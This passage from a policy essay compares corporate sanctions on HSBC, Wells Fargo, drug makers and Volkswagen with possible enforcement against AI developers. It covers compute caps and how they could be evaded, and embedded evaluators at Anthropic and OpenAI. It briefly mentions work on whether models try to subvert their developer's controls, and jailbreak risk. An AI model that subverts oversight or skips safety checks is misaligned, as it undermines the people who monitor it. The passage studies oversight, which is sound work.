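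The public never saw the full report. An HSBC mortgage customer asked the federal court in Brooklyn to release it, and in January 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered it published with redactions. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, arguing that staff would be less candid with a monitor whose reports became public, and that criminals could learn where the bank's defences were weak. In July 2017 an appeals court sided with them. It held that Gleeson had no general authority to supervise the agreement, so the report was not a court document that the public had a right to read.

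The agreement ended on schedule in December 2017, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Within weeks HSBC signed another deferred prosecution agreement, over traders who had misused clients' confidential information in 2010 and 2011. That conduct came before the monitor, so it isn't evidence that the monitor failed. Bank records that journalists published in 2020 as the *FinCEN Files* cast more doubt on whether the settlement worked. They showed HSBC moving millions of dollars for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, after the settlement and after the bank had learned of the suspected fraud.

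It is hard to tell from this whether the monitor worked, because HSBC might have hired the thousands of compliance staff anyway to placate its regulators. The wider evidence is also thin. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether deferred prosecution agreements achieved their aims. Simply comparing companies with and without monitors would mislead, because prosecutors impose monitors on the companies they trust least. A monitor probably raises the chance of detecting the next violation, because outsiders are reading the company's files, but whether the company fears detection depends on what prosecutors would do about the violation.

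Prosecutors had been unwilling to risk a conviction in 2012, so HSBC had reason to doubt that they would risk one in 2015 over a monitor's dissatisfaction. A conviction would still have raised the question of whether the bank could keep its charter. Prosecutors did follow through against UBS, a Swiss bank, which pleaded guilty in 2015 after they decided it had broken an earlier agreement. Boeing, which prosecutors accused in 2024 of breaking its agreement, is a less encouraging example.

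Federal prosecutors have since become less likely to impose monitors. In a May 2025 memo, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told them to impose one only where the expected benefit outweighs the cost and the burden on the business. They must consider whether the misconduct is likely to recur, whether another regulator already oversees the company, and how good its compliance programme has become. The memo also calls for caps on monitors' hourly rates and for approved budgets. The department reviewed its existing monitorships at the same time and ended some early. Limiting monitors' fees is reasonable, since a monitor paid by the hour has little reason to finish. But a frontier AI developer has no equivalent of a bank's on-site examiners, so under the memo's criteria it would be one of the stronger candidates for a monitor.

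### Growth caps at Wells Fargo and TD Bank

Regulators limited Wells Fargo's growth as well as fining it. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its employees had opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In 2016 the bank paid $185 million in penalties. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The limit would apply until the bank had improved its governance and risk controls and an outside reviewer had checked the work.

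Wells Fargo at first expected to escape the cap within a year or so, but the Federal Reserve didn't lift it until June 2025, after more than seven years. Bloomberg estimated in 2020 that the cap had already cost the bank about $4 billion in profit. The total can be roughly estimated by comparison with JPMorgan, whose assets grew by nearly 60% between 2017 and 2024. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 40%, steadily over seven years, and earned 1% a year on the extra assets, then by the end it was missing about $780 billion in assets and $7.8 billion a year in profit, and had lost about $27 billion in profit overall. The true loss could be well below that, because new business needs capital and may earn less than existing business. Even a third of $27 billion would be almost fifty times the 2016 penalties.

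A cap also solves part of the commitment problem. Wells Fargo's branches stayed open, its borrowers kept their loans, and competitors could take the business it had to turn away, so the state lost little by keeping the cap in place. The Federal Reserve made one narrow exception in April 2020, when it let the bank exceed the limit to make emergency pandemic loans to small businesses. The cap remained for another five years.

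Wells Fargo changed a good deal. Two chief executives left after the scandal, the second of them, Tim Sloan, in 2019, and Charles Scharf was hired from outside. Scharf has said that the bank added about 10,000 people in risk and control jobs and spent about $2.5 billion more a year on them than in 2018. This is better evidence of changed conduct than anything in the HSBC case, because Wells Fargo could not grow until its regulator was satisfied. But progress was slow. The OCC fined the bank $250 million in 2021 for failing to fix earlier problems, and in 2022 the bank agreed to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts.

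In 2024 American authorities combined these tools against TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian group. The bank pleaded guilty that October to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate programme to prevent it. Criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. TD paid about $3 billion and accepted a monitor. The OCC capped the assets of the group's two American banks at their existing total of about $434 billion, and could make them shrink by up to 7% if they missed deadlines for fixing the problems. The crimes resembled HSBC's, but this time prosecutors got a conviction, the OCC left the charters in place, and the bank stayed open. Punishing TD was less dangerous than punishing HSBC, since fewer foreign banks depended on it. Even so, the case shows that authorities in 2012 had more options than a deferred agreement or a financial disaster.

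### What a growth cap could mean for an AI developer

A cap on an AI developer's assets would make little sense, because its most dangerous product may be a file of model weights. Regulators could instead limit the computing power the developer uses to train a model, or limit its release of models more capable than those it already sells. Existing customers would keep their service in both cases, which would make the punishment easier for the state to impose.

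Even a short cap of this kind could hurt a developer. If METR's trend continued, rivals' models could handle tasks nearly 80% longer after three months. A developer that could not advance during that time would lose much of the lead it had gained by skipping a safety test. The cap would weaken its competitive position, which Cristian Trout thought mattered most to developers.

If a regulator limited only releases, the developer could keep training a stronger model and using it internally, including to build the next one, and would have a better product when the cap ended. A limit on training covers that risk but is easier to evade. Engineers could use the permitted computing power more efficiently, split one large training run into several smaller ones, or move the work to a partner. A regulator would need to see how the company used all of its chips, which is harder than reading a bank's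 quarterly accounts.

The regulator would also need a condition for lifting the cap. Wells Fargo had to repair the kind of controls that bank examiners have tested for decades. Regulators have no comparable standard for judging when a developer's safety work is good enough, so lifting an open-ended cap could become a political negotiation. A cap tied to specific failures would be more workable. It could bar the company from larger training runs until it has completed the tests it skipped and an outsider has confirmed the results.

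A government order has already taken AI models off the market. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, reported in June that Anthropic had withdrawn the two models. The government cited the risk of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, which Anthropic called minimal. By 1 July the company was restoring Fable 5 with extra safeguards, including an older model that takes over when a request triggers security controls, according to Crosman's *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (2026). This was a brief shutdown on security grounds rather than a penalty for breaking a safety law, but it changed the product within weeks, far faster than the Federal Reserve changed Wells Fargo.

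### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since autumn 2026, two developers have had outsiders working inside them, though no settlement required it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR is therefore more financially independent than HSBC's monitor was.

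OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work is narrower and mostly brief. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developer's controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

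| | HSBC's monitor | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company agreed | To avoid prosecution | Its own choice | Its own choice |
| Who receives the findings | The bank, prosecutors and regulators | The public | The public |
| What the company can keep back | The full report stayed sealed | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, and some of what employees say |
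| If the company obstructs | Prosecutors could revive the charges | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |

Anthropic and OpenAI have different powers over what their outside evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report. It can require redactions in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

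Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no document showing it, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. Conversations are still useful because investigators often learn from them which documents to request, but the rule keeps some of the most telling evidence from the public.

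METR has already used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. HSBC's customers and shareholders got nothing that specific from five years of monitoring. Such a judgment would be very useful to an attorney general who wanted to know whether a developer was following its safety framework.

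Critics doubt that such arrangements can restrain a developer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few people, has close social ties to AI company staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The complaint about staff numbers is fair, given that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Anthropic likens its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but those examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot dismiss them.

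Evaluators' lack of authority matters most when their findings are bad. A developer gains from admitting them while their reports are only mildly critical, because openness reassures customers and investors. If evaluators found that the company had knowingly released a dangerous model, it would have a strong reason to narrow their access or let the agreement lapse. Doing so would look terrible, which is a real deterrent for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is, but a weaker one for a company that is falling behind and short of money.

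A law could give evaluators the protection they lack by requiring every large developer to admit them, forbidding developers to dismiss them without the regulator's consent, and letting them take evidence of a violation straight to the attorney general. It should also preserve METR's existing right to publish, because a prosecutor who reads a damning report in private can still decide, as Holder apparently did, that acting on it would be too dangerous.

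## Drug companies: large fines and repeat violations

The growth cap on Wells Fargo probably cost the bank far more than any fine, but American authorities have punished drug companies mainly with very large fines. Abrams and Wolfe (2024), in *Thirty-One Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties*, counted 482 settlements between drug manufacturers and the federal and state governments from 1991 to 2021, worth $62.3 billion in total. If large fines stop companies from offending again, repeat violations should be rare in this industry.

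A count made for the campaign group Public Citizen found that 41 drug companies had settled with the federal government more than once. Pfizer did so 15 times, Novartis 12 times, and GlaxoSmithKline and Bristol Myers Squibb nine times each. A 2020 study by Denis Arnold, Oscar Jerome Stewart and Tammy Beck in the medical journal *JAMA* found that 22 of 26 large drug companies had paid penalties between 2003 and 2016, totalling $33 billion.

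UNC Charlotte's *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices* reports that most of the companies had engaged in illegal activity for four years or more. Arnold takes this as a sign that the violations were intentional, but it could equally mean that the authorities were slow to catch them. He also cites the four companies without penalties as proof that a large drug company can obey the law, though those companies may have been better at hiding violations.

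### Penalties compared with sales

The best recent evidence on the size of the fines concerns kickbacks, payments or other rewards that a company gives doctors and others to get its drugs prescribed. *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025* (Liu, Ross and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 resolved cases against drug manufacturers, found by searching Justice Department press releases. The penalties came to 2.2% of the companies' US revenue from the drugs involved during the years of the alleged kickbacks.

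*Drug company penalties for paying kickbacks to doctors* (Silverman, 2026) gives the totals behind this figure. In the 46 cases with complete sales data, companies paid $10.25 billion and the drugs brought in $458.6 billion. Teva, for example, paid $425 million over its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, about 1.1% of the $37 billion the drug had earned in the ten years at issue.

The median time from the alleged misconduct to the settlement was 3.8 years. Eleven companies settled more than once, and Novartis settled four times. No court found a company liable in any of the 64 cases. Fifty-three ended in civil settlements, two in criminal settlements and nine in both.

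The study therefore measures settled allegations, and a company may settle a case it could have won. Revenue is also very different from the profit on a violation, because doctors would have prescribed most of these drugs anyway. If kickbacks added little to Copaxone's sales, $425 million may have been more than Teva gained. Liu and colleagues counted the whole penalty when a press release did not separate the kickbacks from other offences, which makes the percentage too high. But they also assumed that kickbacks continued throughout the alleged period, which may make it too low.

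Even so, the 2.2% figure shows how little a violation had to achieve in order to pay. Suppose that the authorities punished every violation. A company would still come out ahead if kickbacks raised its profit by more than 2.2% of the drug's revenue. One more pill costs little to make, so suppose also that 80 cents of each extra dollar of sales is profit, after the cost of the kickbacks. The share of sales that the kickbacks must produce is then

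2.2% ÷ 0.8 = 2.75%.

For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, paying kickbacks is profitable if they generate more than $27.5 million of those sales. If the chance of punishment is only one in four, the threshold falls to $6.9 million. Delay lowers it further, because for a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, a 2.2% penalty paid 3.8 years later is equivalent to about 1.5% today.

Companies presumably hope for much more than 2.75%. In an interview with Armstrong for *Pharmaceutical Executive*, Lewis Morris, then chief counsel to the inspector general of the US health department, discussed unlawful marketing that raises a drug's market share by 20%. If sales also rose by 20%, the gain on the assumptions above would be about 13% of revenue, six times the average penalty. Nobody knows how many of the 64 cases came close to that. The best-selling drugs also dominate the 2.2% average,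 so some companies may well have lost money on their violations. But the fines look too small to work as a general deterrent.

For a developer that earns nearly all its revenue from AI models, the EU AI Act's maximum fine is about as light as the drug companies' fines. The maximum is 3% of one year's turnover. If revenue is steady, that is less than 2.2% of sales made during the violation once it has lasted about 16 months.

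Raising a fine does little if the fine remains trivial. In Sweden, where the drug industry polices its own advertising, the standard fine for a misleading advertisement rose from €1,100 to as much as €15,800 for a serious offence. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* reports that the number of rulings against companies did not fall. This is weak evidence against fines in general, because the fines for antidepressant advertisements between 1994 and 2003 amounted to 0.009% of antidepressant sales. Fourteen times that would still be only about 0.13%.

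### Pfizer's $2.3 billion settlement

In September 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, then the largest health care fraud settlement in the Justice Department's history. The case was mostly about off-label promotion, which means marketing a drug for uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. Doctors may prescribe drugs for such uses, but the law restricts how manufacturers promote them. Pfizer had promoted Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug, for uses and doses that the FDA had refused to approve because of safety concerns. Pfizer withdrew Bextra in 2005 because it increased the risk of heart attacks.

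The $2.3 billion consisted of a $1.195 billion criminal fine, $105 million in forfeited money and a $1 billion civil settlement. The civil settlement also covered three other drugs and alleged kickbacks. The total was a record, but *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts it at less than three weeks of Pfizer's sales. HSBC's penalty three years later was about five weeks of the bank's income.

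The government learned of the violations from insiders. John Kopchinski, a Pfizer sales representative, had refused to promote Bextra for unapproved uses and lost his job. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Kopchinski received $51.5 million, according to Woolner's *AIG of drugmakers, Pfizer is too big to be guilty*, and the six whistleblowers together received more than $102 million. Abrams and Wolfe attribute 112 of the 214 federal settlements with drug companies from 1991 to 2021 at least partly to such lawsuits.

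California's SB 53 protects some AI employees against retaliation but doesn't offer them a share of a penalty. Pfizer's whistleblowers got about 15% of the federal part of the civil settlement. Even a 15% share of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty would be only $150,000, which would hardly compensate an AI researcher for losing a career.

The settlement also suggests that an earlier penalty had failed to deter Pfizer. POGO's *Big Penalties for Big Pharma* recounts that in May 2004 Pfizer settled another case of unlawful promotion for more than $430 million and promised to prevent any repetition. That case concerned misconduct at Warner-Lambert before Pfizer bought the company. Michael Loucks, the acting US attorney in Massachusetts, said that while Pfizer was in his office negotiating over Warner-Lambert, it was violating the same laws in its other operations.

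This is strong evidence that Pfizer had little fear of prosecution, since it knew at the time that prosecutors were investigating this kind of conduct. It is weaker evidence that the 2004 penalty failed, because at least some of the conduct came before it. Woolner says that Kopchinski lived on retirement savings for six years after Pfizer fired him, which puts the dismissal in about 2003. When settlements take years, a company can settle twice for conduct that came before its first penalty. It can also inherit violations by buying another company, as Pfizer did. Counts of repeat settlements therefore overstate how often companies offend again after a punishment.

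Purdue Pharma is a clearer example. An affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading marketing of the opioid OxyContin, and in 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to crimes it committed from 2007 to 2017. Abrams and Wolfe list the 2020 settlement as $8.3 billion, but Purdue was already in bankruptcy and could never have paid all of it.

### Exclusion, a sanction too severe to use

Exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid would have hurt Pfizer much more than a fine. Medicare insures Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people, and Medicaid insures people with low incomes. If the health department's inspector general excludes a company, neither programme will pay for anything it makes. The inspector general must exclude a company convicted of a crime related to the programmes, and may exclude one for some misconduct without a conviction, according to GAO's *Office of Inspector General's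 Use of Agreements* (2018).

Lawyers argue in an analysis published by Mondaq that the federal programmes buy so many drugs that essentially no manufacturer could survive exclusion. They compare an indictment that could lead to exclusion with the one that destroyed Arthur Andersen. The comparison is fairer for drug companies than for most others, because a conviction would take away a drug company's main customer.

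Prosecutors told CNN that excluding Pfizer would probably cause it to collapse, interrupt the supply of its drugs to patients, and put employees who had nothing to do with the fraud out of work. To avoid this, they charged a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc. (Griffin and Segal, 2010, *Feds found Pfizer too big to nail*). Even Kopchinski's lawyer, Erika Kelton, accepted that the government had to balance punishing Pfizer against the harm to patients.

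The subsidiary was four levels below Pfizer in the chain of ownership. It was created on the day that Pfizer and federal officials agreed it would plead guilty, according to Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary*. That was apparently an earlier deal, because the same subsidiary had agreed to plead guilty in a kickback case in 2007, which Pfizer announced in *Pharmacia Subsidiaries Reach $34.7 Million Settlement with DOJ*. The subsidiary therefore agreed to plead guilty twice, though it had never sold any drugs. The government excluded it from Medicare, while Pfizer continued to sell its products.

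In practice, mandatory exclusion moved the commitment problem to an earlier stage. The inspector general had to exclude anyone who was convicted, but prosecutors still decided whom to charge and with what. Mandatory exclusion also helps to explain why none of the 64 kickback cases ended with a court finding of liability. A company will pay a lot to avoid a trial that could lead to exclusion, and prosecutors may not want to win such a trial.

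Even a severe threat adds little to the expected penalty if officials are very unlikely to carry it out. Suppose exclusion would cost a company $50 billion, but the company thinks it has only a one in a thousand chance of being excluded if the government catches it in a serious violation. Exclusion then adds $50 million to the expected penalty. A $2.3 billion fine that the company was sure to receive would add 46 times as much.

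The threat of exclusion does have some value in negotiations. The Mondaq analysis argues that a company will accept almost any terms that avoid exclusion, which helps prosecutors win large settlements. But the more confident a company is that the government would never exclude it, the less it will pay. Morris described such a company's attitude as "you can't get me, because I'm just too precious".

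Congress tried to stop companies from using subsidiaries in this way. Under a provision of the 2010 health care law, due to take effect in January 2011, a subsidiary's offence would get its parent excluded too, according to 340B Informed's *Small provision in health care reform law could have a big effect* (2010). Yet Public Citizen's *Twenty-Seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (2018) reports no known case of the government excluding a parent company. In 2026 the health secretary gave the agency that runs Medicare the power to exclude companies alongside the inspector general, according to McDermott's *CMS enforcement arsenal expands to share OIG's exclusion authority*. This may lead to more exclusions of clinics and small suppliers, but it is unlikely to matter much to large manufacturers, because the government could already exclude them and didn't want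 to.

Prosecutors can also resolve a case without a conviction. In August 2026 the drug company Veloxis admitted liability in a kickback case and received a deferred prosecution agreement, partly because it had voluntarily disclosed evidence, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ's $46M Veloxis Settlement Signals Deeper Scrutiny of Pharma Referral Arrangements*.

Morris suggested several punishments that would be easier to use. The government could make a company sell a life-saving drug to another manufacturer. It could require the company to give up its exclusive right to sell a drug that it had marketed illegally. Or it could give a parent company six months to sell the offending subsidiary, with exclusion to follow if it failed. All of these would hurt the company without taking a drug away from patients, much as the growth cap hurt Wells Fargo without closing its branches.

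Exclusion might be a more credible threat against an AI developer than against Pfizer. Developers sell mainly to businesses and consumers, so losing federal contracts would hurt but not destroy them. The Defense Department has also already shown it will move its work away from Anthropic. The closest equivalent to excluding Pfizer would be an order to stop selling AI models to anyone, which would be much harder for a government to carry out.

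### Corporate integrity agreements

The inspector general usually signs a corporate integrity agreement with a company instead of excluding it. According to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*, the company accepts obligations, typically for five years, and the inspector general agrees not to seek its exclusion. The company must appoint a compliance officer, write standards of conduct and train its staff, and it often has to hire outside reviewers. It reports regularly to the inspector general's office, which assigns someone to read the reports and visit the company. Pfizer's 2009 agreement also required senior executives and board members to certify compliance every year.

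The inspector general can fine a company that breaks its agreement, or exclude it if the breach is serious enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that only four of the 652 agreements signed between July 2005 and July 2017 led to exclusion. The inspector general imposed 41 fines, with a median of $18,000. Pfizer sells that much in less than 15 seconds, but about half of the agreements were with doctors' practices, hospitals and nursing homes, and $18,000 is a real punishment for a small practice. GAO did not test whether the numbers were low because most signatories complied or because the inspector general was lenient.

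Morris thought the agreements had "a great beneficial effect" and said compliance officers would agree. He also said salespeople privately complained about them, which is slightly better evidence, because they would have little reason to complain if the agreements changed nothing. But Morris was defending his own office's programme. Pfizer, however, had signed three such agreements before 2009, and Reshma Ramachandran, one of the researchers behind the 2026 kickback study, told Silverman that many repeat offenders had signed them without much change. Nearly half of the 64 kickback settlements came with such an agreement.

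Neither side has a proper comparison. That would require data on how similar companies behaved without an agreement, and on when each violation happened rather than when the company settled. The agreements probably make some violations easier to detect, but they have the same weakness as HSBC's monitorship. A company that was too important to exclude when it signed is usually still too important to exclude when it breaks the agreement.

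### The fall in off-label promotion cases

Some evidence suggests that the large fines changed how companies market drugs. Penalties for unlawful promotion fell by 94%, from $8.7 billion in 2012 and 2013 to $527 million in 2016 and 2017, according to Public Citizen. The timing fits deterrence reasonably well. If these cases took about as long as the kickback cases, the later settlements mostly concerned conduct from 2012 or 2013, when every drug company knew what Pfizer had paid. Morris had already said in the interview, around 2010, that most companies understood they could no longer give doctors free dinners and golf trips.

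Other explanations are also possible. In December 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug sales representative, Alfred Caronia, because the government had prosecuted him for speech promoting a lawful off-label use. The ruling made it riskier to prosecute companies for truthful statements about unapproved uses, so prosecutors may have brought fewer cases even if the marketing had not changed. But the ruling can't be the whole explanation, because settlements for overcharging government health programmes, which don't involve free speech, also fell, from 78 to three.

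Weaker enforcement could explain both declines. Christopher Morten, who also worked on the kickback study, thinks the Justice Department has long underinvested in enforcement. But the number of federal settlements with drug companies rose from 22 to 29 over the same period, while the average penalty fell from $394 million to $97 million. With so few cases, the absence of a handful of very large ones could account for much of the drop.

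Companies may also have replaced one unlawful practice with another. RAPS's *Kickback Allegation Settlements Pile Up for Pharma* describes later cases, including one against Pfizer, in which the government accused companies of covering Medicare patients' share of the cost of a drug so that the patients would keep buying it. Teva's Copaxone case also involved such payments. Drug and device makers still paid doctors $12.1 billion between 2013 and 2022, although paying doctors is often legal.

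The fines probably did reduce the most blatant off-label marketing. Such marketing was unusually easy to expose because a company had to instruct a whole sales force to do it, and any salesperson could become rich by reporting it.

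## Volkswagen and the punishment of individual managers

American prosecutors usually punished drug companies but not their managers. When they caught the German carmaker Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests, they made the company pay more than it had probably received for the cars, and they sent two of its employees to prison. German courts convicted higher-ranking people, but took much longer to do so.

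### How Volkswagen cheated and what it paid

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. They couldn't build one that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so they wrote software to cheat the official test. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published driving pattern. When the software detected the pattern, it kept emissions within the limits. On the road it turned the emission controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In 2014 the engineers improved the software by making it also check the angle of the steering wheel.

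Outsiders found the discrepancy by testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the tests from West Virginia University, which published the results in March 2014. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then questioned Volkswagen for about 18 months, while its employees blamed technical faults. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015. Roberts and Spector (2017) reported in *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for Role in Emissions Fraud* that it had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States and put the software in about 11 million worldwide.

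In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It had already agreed to settlements worth $15.7 billion, much of which went to buying back cars and compensating owners. The total of $20 billion is about $34,000 for each affected car sold in the United States, probably more than the average one sold for. By comparison, the drug companies' kickback penalties were 2.2% of sales. Fortune (2017) reported that federal guidelines allowed a criminal fine of up to $34.1 billion, and that the Justice Department had at first sought significantly more than it got.

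A penalty that large didn't deter Volkswagen because nobody there had reason to expect it. In 1998, seven truck-engine makers settled similar claims over 1.3 million engines and paid a civil penalty of $83.4 million, or $64 an engine. The chance of detection also looked low, since the official test could not reveal the software. If cheating earned $3,000 a car, even a company that expected getting caught to cost $34,000 a car would have gone ahead as long as it put the chance of discovery below 9%.

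Volkswagen also accepted a monitor, Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general. Thompson started in 2017 and finished in September 2020, after a 90-day extension that gave the company more time to test its reforms. The reforms included a single code of conduct and a larger whistleblower system, according to the Associated Press (2020). Volkswagen said that Thompson's last audit report had found no new violations of the relevant settlements.

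That is fairly good evidence about emissions, because the civil settlement made Volkswagen test its cars on the road with the type of equipment that had exposed its cheating. But the company had also stopped selling diesel cars in the United States, so it had fewer opportunities to cheat. It did violate competition law in the meantime. In 2025 the European Commission fined it about €128 million for its part in a recycling cartel that lasted until 2017, two years after the emissions scandal broke.

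### Who went to prison

*A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence* (Davies, 2017) reports that American prosecutors had charged eight people by the end of 2017, and that five of them were still at large. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so the Americans could punish only those they could arrest outside Germany. James Liang, an engineer, lived in California. Federal agents arrested Oliver Schmidt, a manager, in Miami during a visit to the country.

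The table lists the main convictions. A range in the last column counts from the end and from the start of the person's involvement.

| Person | Position | Sentence | Years from offence to guilty plea or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | 40 months in prison, $200,000 fine | 1–10 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the US environment and engineering office | 84 months in prison, $400,000 fine | 2 |
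| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary | 21 months suspended, €1.1 million payment | Up to 8 |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development | 54 months in prison, under appeal | 14–18 |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | 31 months in prison, under appeal | At least 10 |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development for the Volkswagen brand | 15 months suspended, under appeal | 10–13 |
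| A department head | Below the three above | 22 months suspended, under appeal | At least 10 |

Schmidt's sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, though he played no part in designing the software. He learned about it in the summer of 2015, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. That August, on management's instructions, he met regulators twice and tried to get more diesel cars approved without telling them what he knew. Judge Sean Cox said Schmidt had seen the cover-up as a chance to "climb the corporate ladder". But Cox also said that "senior management has not been held accountable", according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Former VW Manager Sentenced to Seven Years in Emissions Cheating Scandal* (2017).

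Liang had cooperated with investigators. According to DW, prosecutors asked for at most three years in prison and a $20,000 fine, but Cox imposed a longer term and ten times the fine. The maximum was seven years, so cooperation probably still helped. However, prosecutors who want junior employees to give evidence against their superiors need judges to reward it clearly.

Stadler is the most senior person convicted so far. *Ex-Audi boss given suspended sentence in 'dieselgate' case* (DW, 2023) reports that he admitted in a 2023 plea deal that he had let manipulated cars stay on sale after the scandal became public. His lawyer said that Stadler hadn't known about the manipulation but had recognised it as a possibility (BusinessLIVE, 2023). This matters for deterrence because German law can treat people as having intended a wrong if they foresaw that it was likely and accepted it. A manager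 who suspects the truth and decides not to ask therefore still risks conviction. Stadler and his two co-defendants appealed a week after the verdict.

In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four more former managers of fraud after a trial of almost four years. The defendants said they were scapegoats, and the presiding judge, Christian Schütz, partly agreed. He said that many people had developed the engines and that some who played key roles had never faced charges, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). He also accused witnesses of deliberately giving false or vague evidence. The department head in the table, who was the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities, received a suspended sentence seven months longer than that of Neusser, the highest-ranking defendant.

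Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, may never get a verdict. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that prosecutors allege he knew of the software by May 2014. He denies any responsibility. His trial began in September 2024 but stopped within days after he had an accident. *VW-Dieselskandal* (Knauth, 2026) reported in November that the court had provisionally discontinued the case because he was unfit to stand trial.

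A fifth fraud trial opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026, more than eleven years after the discovery. It has six defendants, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the software and failing in their duty to stop production and sales. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearings, the last in December 2028, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre*. German prosecutors have clearly been persistent, but a manager today could reasonably expect to retire before a case like this ended.

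### Three ways to make managers answerable

In most of the Volkswagen cases, prosecutors had to show what each manager knew. American food and drug law has a stricter rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which doesn't require that proof. The Supreme Court established it in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and clarified it three decades later in the case of John Park. Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses in 1971, wrote to Park, and found rodents there again in 1972. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him anyway, and the trial court fined him $250.

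In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he meant to break the law or even knew of the violation. An executive can escape liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and a second up to three.

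Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, and the punishments have usually been light. Its best-known targets were three Purdue Pharma executives: Michael Friedman, the president, Howard Udell, the chief lawyer, and Paul Goldenheim, the former medical director. In 2007 they pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over the misleading marketing of OxyContin. They paid a total of $34.5 million and got probation. The health department also barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, though an appeals court later told it to justify the length of the ban.

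The executives' convictions did not reform Purdue, which went on to commit the crimes it pleaded guilty to in 2020. The Massachusetts attorney general later alleged that the company's board had voted to pay Friedman and Udell millions of dollars after their guilty pleas. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that prosecutors had wanted to charge the three executives with felonies, but that senior Justice Department officials refused. The case is therefore better evidence against lenient punishment than against personal liability.

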